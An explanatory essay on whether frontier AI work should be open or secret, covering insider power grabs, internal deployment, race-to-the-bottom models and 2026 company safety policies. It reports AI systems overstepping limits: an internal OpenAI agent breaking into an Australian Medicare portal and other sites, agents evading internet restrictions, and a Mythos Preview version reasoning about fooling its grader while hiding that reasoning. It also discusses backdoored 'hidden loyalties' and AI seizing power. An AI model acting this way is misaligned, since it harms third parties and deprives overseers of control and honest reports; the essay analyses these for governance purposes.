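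The people in charge would face decisions that no small group is well placed to make. They might have to decide whether the AI should obey the company or the government when the two disagree, and whether to pay for a slow redesign that would let people monitor the AI's reasoning. Before the first atomic test, Manhattan Project physicists checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Kokotajlo expects equally serious arguments over AGI, based less on calculation and more on speculation.

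He is pessimistic about the fourth step because, although most faults in an AI system leave people free to notice and correct them, some would lead the system to hide the fault or resist correction. If the system is more capable than its overseers and has access to everything they use, one such fault could be enough for a catastrophe.

### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind

Kokotajlo had believed that openness would intensify the race to AGI, and that the winner would be someone who neglected safety or used AGI to seize power. He had thought the best protection was for responsible people to build AGI first.

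He now thinks that competitors will race about as hard as they can regardless of what anyone announces. He also expects the Chinese government to learn about an American project through spying, as the Soviet Union learned about the atomic bomb, so secrecy would mostly keep the American public uninformed. He had treated openness as a single scale from total secrecy to published weights, but he now favours telling the public what the latest systems can do and letting scientists study them, while keeping the weights away from terrorists.

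He had also underestimated how power would tempt even well-meaning leaders. For example, they might fear being put on trial for reckless decisions they made during the race, and ask their AI how to avoid a trial.

Kokotajlo says he is not confident in any of this. His claim about competitors is the easiest to doubt. American companies don't have intelligence services to spy on one another, so one could learn a great deal from a rival's announcement even if the Chinese government already knew its contents.

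### How insiders could seize power

A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to take power, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a leader could make them loyal to him alone and would no longer depend on people who might refuse his orders.

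The head of an AI project could also build a hidden loyalty into its AI systems. Davidson and his co-authors give the example of military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Once AI systems help design their successors, that loyalty could pass from one generation to the next. Even publishing the systems' weights might not reveal the loyalty.

A few executives or officials could gradually gain power without tampering with a system if they alone had access to one far better than any other at hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons design. Employees already have access that customers don't. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request. Some employees can also rewrite an internal system's instructions, so a single person could turn it to a harmful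 purpose.

These dangers depend on secrecy to different degrees. A hidden loyalty works only if nobody finds it, and exclusive access is much harder to abuse if outsiders know what the system can do. But a president could openly replace soldiers with obedient machines. Preventing that would take rules about whom the machines obey, as well as openness.

A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that an attempted coup would make it easier for AI to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily ask other people to supervise it. The decision to attempt a coup could therefore create both the danger of human takeover and the danger of losing control of AI.

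### What researchers expect companies to do

Kokotajlo's second step is a prediction about company leaders, and many AI researchers share it. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and asked whether companies would release models good enough to speed up AI research. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, 10 expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, including three who said it would vary by company.

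The most common reason for expecting secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that selling such a model would also speed up competitors' research. In ten interviews, people pointed out that chips serving customers can't run experiments at the same time. One interviewee thought $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. In six interviews, people mentioned security, including the risk that competitors would distil a released model.

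The main reason people expected release was money, which also came up in ten interviews. One startup founder said that the laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show investors growing revenue. In seven interviews, people expected governments to intervene, and one person predicted that the FBI would raid a company that kept such a model to itself.

A company could satisfy its investors and still keep its best model to itself. One researcher expected companies to train a large model, distil it into cheaper ones and sell only those. This would explain why, by a broader count from Field and colleagues, 17 of the 25 expected advanced coding and research systems to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments.

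The reasons participants gave are more informative than the percentages. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, but only 25 agreed to take part, and ten of those were recruited through personal contacts and recommendations. They also used Claude to sort the answers into categories. Even if the sample were random, a result of ten out of 20 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

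### How long recent models stayed inside

Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February 2026. Six weeks later, on 7 April, it published its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks. That gap is shorter than Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months, but he counts from when a capability first exists, which may be well before staff can use it widely.

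Most customers waited longer than six weeks. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, Anthropic initially gave access to selected organisations, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. In June, Anthropic released a new model in two configurations, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026). If that was the first comparable model open to ordinary customers, they got access to one more than three months after Anthropic's staff did.

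OpenAI revealed more about GPT-6 Astra before releasing it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that by 10 August OpenAI had said publicly that it was pausing parts of its work on the model. It began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that day that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Few people would say that Astra meets Kokotajlo's strict definition, but OpenAI thought it might have AGI, and it told reporters about the model and started selling it.

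These cases are evidence that leading companies don't always hide their most powerful systems. They can't show how often companies do hide them, because outsiders can only count the models that have been announced. OpenAI's mathematics model had no name or release date when the company published its proofs in October, so nobody outside the company could say how long the gap before its release would be.

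If AI sped up research, a lead that stayed the same in months would grow in ability. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a system six months ahead is 7 points ahead. Epoch AI compares a gap of 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If AI doubled the pace of progress inside a company, a six-month lead would be 14 points. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive on average, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). Progress probably sped up by much less, since research also depends on chips and people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them.

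### Who checked the models

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's behaviour before using it more widely as an agent inside the company. Staff then used the model "quite broadly", often with more freedom and less human involvement than earlier models had, according to a passage quoted in *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. OpenAI also required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use and monitored the model's full record of actions and reasoning.

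Nearly all the severe incidents that Anthropic reported involved earlier versions of Mythos Preview, which the public never used. In one training episode, the model reasoned about how to avoid detection by the program grading its work, but left that reasoning out of its written notes. This is a mild example of the fault Kokotajlo fears most. Insiders at Anthropic caught the problem, and the company says the final version is greatly improved, but outsiders know about the episode only because Anthropic published it.

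A few outsiders tested the model or the company's safeguards. AISI had early access to Mythos Preview and found that it completed expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Since one outsider found that much in three weeks, Kokotajlo is probably right that more reviewers would catch more faults. He estimates that his proposals would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem.

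But Anthropic chose to let these outsiders in. Kwon and Casper point out that when a company releases a model publicly, users complain, researchers test it and journalists write about it, whether or not the company wants them to. None of this happens with a model used only internally. The US nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants, whereas in January 2026 AI regulators mostly had to rely on what companies chose to tell them.

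### The Medicare breach

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was working on a request to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

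| Date | Event | Days since breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |

For much of the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its own agent had done, so it had no secret to keep. The security team found the breach while reviewing records of billions of training and evaluation runs. Kokotajlo worries about a few people knowing everything while the public knows nothing. In this case, the insiders had too many agents to keep track of, and not knowing what the agents did was as much of a problem as not telling the public.

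For the next 29 days, people at OpenAI knew about the breach and the Australian government did not, which fits his argument better. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

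The government was responsible for some of the remaining delay. OpenAI emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The news didn't reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security authorities until nine days after the email.

The breach appears to have done little harm. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records, personal information or passwords. But OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, some of it non-public, and it has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar Australian cases.

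OpenAI also got faster at monitoring its models and disclosing hacks. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company now monitors models in real time during training and told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Public criticism probably helped, and critics could respond only once they knew what had happened.

### Why a secret lead might not last

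Companies need revenue, and a hidden model earns nothing from customers. This is a strong reason to expect companies to release products while investors are paying for data centres. It is not a reason to expect the release of any particular model, because a company can keep its best system secret and earn revenue from its second-best.

Leaks are another obstacle to secrecy, although AI could make them rarer. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of revealing it in any given month. If 1,000 people know, it will almost certainly come out within six months. If AI agents do most of the work and only 30 people know, the chance falls to about 16%. Agents can't resign, and a company can record everything they do.

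A leaker would also need convincing evidence, since the public has heard many exaggerated claims about AI. Physical signs are unlikely to provide it. Nobody could hide a site as large as the one in Texas where OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, but a data centre doing secret research looks much like one serving customers.

Rivals may limit a secret lead more than leaks do. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes a repeating pattern: one lab pulls ahead, others work out how, and the gap closes. By its count, the time open models take to catch up has halved with each generation. If that continues, no small group will be the only one with a powerful system for long.

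But this evidence comes from models that competitors could use and study. The developer of a hidden system may get further ahead while rivals search for its methods. Close competition also does little to improve oversight, because three companies with similar secret systems would have three small groups of insiders, each with a reason to hurry.

Some researchers doubt that any company will secretly make a sudden jump in AI ability. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed objected to the idea that AI will start improving itself all at once, and said the change looked much more gradual. If so, the public will see weaker versions of each dangerous ability before the dangerous version arrives.

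Mythos Preview is a partial counterexample. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyses scores that Anthropic calculated with its own version of the Epoch index. If the trend breaks at Claude Opus 4.6, the fitted rate of progress rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, so two months brought more than eight months of progress at the old rate. This result depends heavily on where the break comes, and the rate less than doubles if it comes one model earlier, at Opus 4.5. The scores themselves, read off Anthropic's graph, rose by about 8 points, or roughly six months of progress at the old rate.

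Even the smallest of these estimates implies a real acceleration, but one well short of a leap from ordinary AI to AGI. Progress could also be smooth inside a company and look sudden to everyone else. If a company improved its system every week but released a version only once a year, 52 small improvements would reach the public as one large one.

### A careful few or a careless many

The case for trusting a small group is that secrecy limits how many groups could cause a disaster. Suppose one inside group has a 5% chance of causing a disaster with a powerful system, and each of 1,000 outside groups has a 0.1% chance. The chance that at least one outside group causes a disaster is about 63%, so the insiders are the safer choice even though they are 50 times as dangerous as any single outside group.

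This is a good argument against publishing the weights of a system that could kill millions of people. It is a much weaker argument for hiding the system's existence, because telling people what a model can do doesn't give 1,000 groups a copy. Secrecy could also raise the insiders' 5% chance of disaster by removing the people who might catch their mistakes. There would probably be more than one inside group, and five groups with a 5% chance each would have a combined chance of about 23%.

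Goertzel and Pitt consider the most favourable version of the closed approach: a select group, chosen for brilliance and moral uprightness, working in a top-secret installation. They argue that outsiders could still subvert the group or its members could fall out, and that nobody should take seriously the group's confidence that it is immune to either.

Some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic, partly over disagreements about safety, so one group that considered itself careful became two competitors.

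In November 2023, OpenAI's board, a handful of people legally required to put the company's mission before profit, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board formally controlled the company but could not overrule the staff, because OpenAI could not operate without them. If AI had been doing their jobs, the board could have ignored the threat. A chief executive with AI to do his staff's work could likewise ignore their attempts to stop him from doing something dangerous.

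## How openness changes the race between developers

Even careful insiders may feel unable to stop work on a dangerous system if a competitor is about to build the same thing. Bostrom's main worry about openness is that it would put every leading developer in this position. If all of them have the same algorithms and code, more developers can work near the frontier and the leader has less time to spare.

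He gives the example of a safety mechanism that engineers can finish only after the rest of the system works, and that takes them another six months. A developer with a year's lead can do this work and still be first, but one with a month's lead would fall behind, perhaps leaving a less careful competitor to shape what happens next. The more competitors near the front, the more likely it is that one will go ahead without the mechanism. If each independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three competitors and 88% with twenty.

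A safe system might also be worse at its job. Bostrom considers one that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead could accept this while its researchers looked for a better way to make the system safe, but in a close race the developer with the slower system would lose.

Secrecy doesn't guarantee a long lead. In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released models that were nearly equal in ability. Publishing their methods might change little among these three, but it could help companies with plenty of chips and worse methods catch up with them.

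### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a mathematical model to study when developers would cut corners on safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first advanced AI:

1. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
2. It chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
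3. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds its AI first and wins.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a competitor's AI works.

The number *e* measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a team thinks a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster.

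Suppose one team has a capability of 2 and chooses complete safety, a level of 1, while another has a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.4. Subtracting safety from capability gives scores of 1 and 1.1, so the less capable team wins, and its AI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. This is common when μ is small, because teams then differ little in capability and can gain a lot by taking risks. When μ is large, the most capable team can usually be careful and still win.

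Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety. They do this for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. In 2013, they thought AI researchers were close to the first case, because the researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

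If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a competitor is worth *se* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain, ε*se*/μ, equals the expected loss, ε/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*).

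The other two cases take more work, but all three give a formula for the chance of disaster. In the middle row, *b* stands for *en* − *e* + 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| No capabilities | 1 − μ/(*en*), or 0 if μ is at least *en* |
| Its own capability | 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)*b*) if μ is below *b*; otherwise *b*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ) |
| Every team's capability | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if μ is below *e*; otherwise add (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ) |

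With five teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 3, the three risks are 1 − 3/5 = 40%, 1 − 15/30 = 50%, and 1 − 3/6 + 2⁶/(6 × 3⁵) ≈ 54%. The next table shows three more examples, all with five teams.

| Enmity | μ | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 40% | 50% | 54% |
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 17% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

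### Why a close rival is dangerous

When all teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team has no reason to cut its safety to win if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster, while a leader that is 1 or more ahead chooses complete safety.

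A team that knows only its own capability can't react to a close rival. If its capability is high, it expects to win comfortably and stays careful, even when another team is just behind.

This explains the large difference at μ = 10 and an enmity of 1. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety whenever the second team is less than 1 behind, which happens 41% of the time. When each team knows only its own capability, it cuts safety only if that capability is below 5. A team that cuts safety can then win only if all five teams' capabilities are below 5, which happens 3% of the time.

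Public knowledge of capabilities sometimes lowers the risk. In the table's last row, where enmity and μ are both low, the risk is 67% if all capabilities are public and 72% if each team knows only its own. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader needs to be only 0.5 ahead to choose complete safety, and when capabilities are public, the teams can see when one of them has that lead.

Adding competitors can also raise or lower the risk. With an enmity of 1 and μ = 10, going from two teams to five raises the risk from about 10% to 22% when all capabilities are public. When teams know only their own capabilities, the same change lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because a weak team that takes chances is less likely to beat four rivals than one. But at μ = 3, the risk rises from 15% to 50% even when teams know only their own capabilities.

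### What publishing methods would change

These scenarios differ only in capability disclosure. No team in the model publishes its methods, so the 54% and 22% figures don't estimate what happens when developers publish their research. Bostrom notes when he cites the model that disclosure can intensify the race even if it doesn't help anyone build AI.

Armstrong and colleagues didn't model published methods, but they are easy to add because only differences in capability affect who wins. Suppose published methods raised the lowest possible capability from 0 to 7 while the highest stayed at 10. The range would shrink from 10 to 3, which has the same effect as lowering μ from 10 to 3. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the risk would rise from 22% to 54% if all capabilities were public, and from 0.5% to 50% if each team knew only its own.

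This supports Bostrom's worry, but real publications would probably narrow the gap between developers by less than this suggests. Mertens and colleagues found that frontier performance depends mostly on compute, and publishing research does not give competitors more chips.

Openness could also reduce enmity. Bostrom argues that developers who expect to share the benefits of advanced AI even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety. In the table, halving enmity at μ = 3 cuts the risk from 54% to 33% when all capabilities are public. But Bostrom adds that openness is not a credible promise to share if a developer can reverse the policy. OpenAI, for example, began with a policy of openness and later retreated from it.

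### When luck matters

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, even if it is ahead by a millionth of a point. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, object that research involves luck. They study two states competing to build a powerful technology. If one state's score is higher by *d*, its chance of winning is

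1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the winner is random, and as *m* grows the state with the higher score becomes almost certain to win. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if it is 6 and 99% if it is 50.

When luck affects who wins, states have less reason to cut safety. In an even race with *m* = 1, a state that cuts its safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning by about 2.5 percentage points, but if it wins, the chance of disaster is 10 points higher. States may therefore stay careful even when they know the race is close.

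Public knowledge also helps when states are far apart in capability, because a state that knows it is well behind has little reason to take risks. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, with an enmity of 0.9, private information is riskier than public information when *m* is below about 6, and less risky when *m* is higher. They agree with the earlier paper that states are at least as safe when they know nobody's capability as when they know only their own.

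The United States hurried to build the atomic bomb partly because it didn't know how far behind Germany was. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to help start the American project if he had known that Germany would fail. If Germany had disclosed its progress, the United States would have had one less reason to hurry, though a wartime government could hardly have trusted Germany's own account.

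Emery-Xu and colleagues also discuss the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. When American officials learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But the Americans had more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of the build-up came after they knew they were ahead, and ignorance can't have been the only cause.

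One example of a close race followed the launch of Sputnik in October 1957, when the United States hurried to put up its own satellite and did so within four months. This case is better evidence of how governments decide how fast to go than of whether they cut safety to go faster.

### Which model fits AI

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works, and high when a new technology is a version of an existing one. Leading AI developers mostly improve and enlarge a design they already know, which suggests a high *m*. But no developer has yet turned a slight lead into a lasting one, because competitors have caught up with their next models. The race would become more decisive if developers came to believe that automating AI research would give the leader a permanent advantage.

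Both models also begin by assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster. This fits AI poorly because the company in second place also trains and uses powerful systems. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser affect safety too, the race becomes more dangerous, because each state bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness. If neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is 0.9, and both states affect safety equally, each chooses a safety level 45% lower than it would if only the winner affected safety.

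*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds that a state that is behind may not use a risky technology until it catches up, if it is only moderately hostile or not very capable. Published methods help such a state catch up, so they could lead it to start using the technology.

In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own. They also note that leading laboratories were publishing results about their capabilities while investing in safety, contrary to what the earlier model predicts. The events of 2026 are a better test, because companies then had to decide whether to pause while competitors were close behind.

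### Anthropic makes its promise conditional

Anthropic's original safety policy implicitly required the company to pause training if its models advanced too fast for its safety procedures, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy specified the protections needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability.

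Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, makes the promise to delay depend on competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
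- **Its competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Anthropic makes no promise to delay if competitors are close and careless, which is almost exactly the situation Bostrom feared. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is right, even if its *Responsible Scaling Policy* doesn't require it. The July edition (2026) still has an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors.

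Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. An executive likewise said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

In its announcement, Anthropic also gave reasons for the change other than competition. It said that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest protections. It cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic also said that it had not yet had to choose between pausing and keeping up with careless competitors, so the change shows only what the company expected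 competition to do.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust laboratories' safety promises at all. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Even if he is right about the wording, a promise can't protect anyone from the effects of intense competition if the developer drops it under that pressure.

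The new promises also require Anthropic to know a lot about its competitors. It can't have clear evidence that nobody else is close if other companies hide their best models, and it admits that it often won't know which situation it is in. Anthropic could be a year ahead and still not delay, because it couldn't be sure of its lead. In that case, capability disclosure would make a pause more likely, as it can in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model when one developer is far ahead.

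### OpenAI pauses anyway

OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026 without a long lead over its competitors. In August, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Axios reported that the company had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that had got around limits on its internet access during training, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Days later, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal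 tests.

These decisions are evidence against the strongest version of Bostrom's worry, in which a developer with close competitors can't pause at all, and against Kokotajlo's view that competitors will race about as hard as they can whatever happens. But the August pause in reinforcement learning lasted only two weeks, and a company could recover from that delay much more easily than from the six months in Bostrom's example.

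OpenAI also had reasons to pause that the race models leave out. In both models, a disaster hurts everyone equally and comes without warning. OpenAI had warnings, and a company whose agents break into other people's computers bears much of the reputational damage itself. OpenAI might be less willing to pause over a danger that had not yet caused an embarrassing incident, which is the kind of danger Bostrom had in mind.

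### Slowing down together

If no company wants to slow down alone, they could agree to slow down together. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested earlier in the year that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally.

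The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Neither promise required the company to slow down alone. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied a few days later that the industry didn't need to slow down together.

Armstrong and colleagues' model shows why an agreement on safety is attractive and why it might fail. With five teams that know neither their own capabilities nor each other's, an enmity of 1 and μ = 3, every team chooses a safety level of 0.6 and has a 20% chance of winning. If they all agreed on complete safety, each would still have a 20% chance, and the risk of disaster would fall from 40% to zero. But a team that secretly cut its safety to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning to about 23%. For that team, the gain would outweigh the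 added danger, so each team has a reason to cheat.

Outside evaluators could make it easier for developers to agree to a pause, if they can see whether a company is cutting corners on safety and other companies trust their reports. Publishing methods and weights would make an agreement harder, because more developers could work near the frontier and would have to join. If only the closed developers paused for a year, the open-weight developers, who trail them by months, could probably catch up before the pause ended.

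## Sharing some things and withholding others

An outside evaluator can tell a company's competitors that the company is being careful without telling them how its models work. This requires opening one part of AI work while keeping the rest closed. Bostrom suggests judging openness separately for each part, to the extent that developers can open that part without revealing much about the others.

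### What each part gives away

| Part opened | What it can also reveal | Can developers open it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods | How to build a better product, or how to get around the safeguards | Depends on the method |
| Capabilities | That an approach works | Mostly, if they publish only test results |
| Incidents | Flaws that nobody has fixed yet | Usually, after a repair |
| Goals and plans | Business strategy | Yes |
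| Methods | Roughly what a system built with them could do | Yes, without the weights |
| Weights | Capabilities, design and many safeguards | No |

Weights are the hardest part of an AI system to share without revealing other parts. Anyone who downloads a model can measure what it can do and see its design, which is needed to run it. Only the training data and recipe can stay hidden. It is much easier to publish a method and withhold the weights, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero.

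Test results reveal less than a method does, but competitors still learn what is possible, as they did from OpenAI's first reasoning model. Letting outsiders use the model gives them better evidence of what it can do, but also lets them distil it. Bostrom adds that if a government can see what a company's system can do, it knows when to step in and take control. Published methods make a takeover less useful, because other organisations, including foreign ones, can already build similar systems.

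Goals and plans are the easiest things to share, and Bostrom generally welcomes openness about them. He expects it to favour projects whose goals appeal to many people, and to build trust between competitors. But stated goals are hard to check. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents about how their models should behave. Outsiders can check the behaviour of released models against these documents, but not that of models the companies use only internally.

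### A safety method that improved the product

Bostrom calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't spill over too much into other kinds of openness. Openness about the best-known safety technique did spill over into other kinds.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the main model learns to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017 as safety work, because it let people teach a machine a goal they couldn't write as a formula. In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements.

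The same procedure makes a language model follow instructions, which is what customers want. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used the technique, later that year. Because the safety method and the commercial method were the same, nobody could have published one and withheld the other.

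Some techniques make systems safer without making them more capable. MIRI's *2018 Update* gives the example of interval arithmetic, in which a computer calculates a lower and an upper bound for each result instead of a single number. Users can see how large the error could be, but no calculation gets faster. A safety method like this would be fine to publish. MIRI contrasts it with probability theory, which can't recognise a picture of a cat but helped researchers develop the systems that can. Someone deciding whether to publish a new idea may not know for years whether it is more like interval arithmetic or probability theory.

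A filter that blocks dangerous requests is closer to interval arithmetic, since it doesn't make the model behind it more capable. But publishing the filter's details could help people evade it. Developers could publish how well it performs and show the details only to testers, although outsiders would then have to trust the testers.

Despite these problems, there is a good argument for opening safety work in particular. Openness lets outsiders improve both a system's safety and its capabilities, but Bostrom suggests that safety gains more. Developers soon find out if they have overestimated a model's abilities, because it fails at its tasks, but they can be wrong about its safety for a long time. Outsiders may also care more about the public good than about the company's profits. He adds that this last argument reverses when the group developing the system is exceptionally altruistic, but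 that most groups will believe this of themselves.

Published safety research can still go unchecked. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The study was a small pilot in which one person judged every paper, and the 95% confidence interval for the true share of papers citing such a check runs up to 28%. The test is also hard to pass, since other teams usually can't repeat a result until after the paper comes out.

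### Whether defenders can use what attackers learn

Published research can help both people who want to cause harm and people who want to prevent it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2019) describes the factors that determine which group gains more. How much attackers gain depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. How much defenders gain depends on how many more people will look for a solution after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it.

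Software flaws often have a good fix. Suppose a few attackers know about a flaw and break into 0.1% of the remaining vulnerable servers each day. If nobody else learns of it for two years, they get into about 52% of the servers. Publishing the flaw attracts more attackers and raises the daily rate to 1%, but it also leads to a fix. If every owner installs the fix after 14 days, attackers get into only 13%. In this example, publication does less harm than silence as long as owners install the fix within about 73 days.

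Security researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the software's maker privately and publish later, often after 90 days. This old form of selective openness tends to work better than publishing immediately or keeping the flaw secret, because the people who can fix it are few and easy to find.

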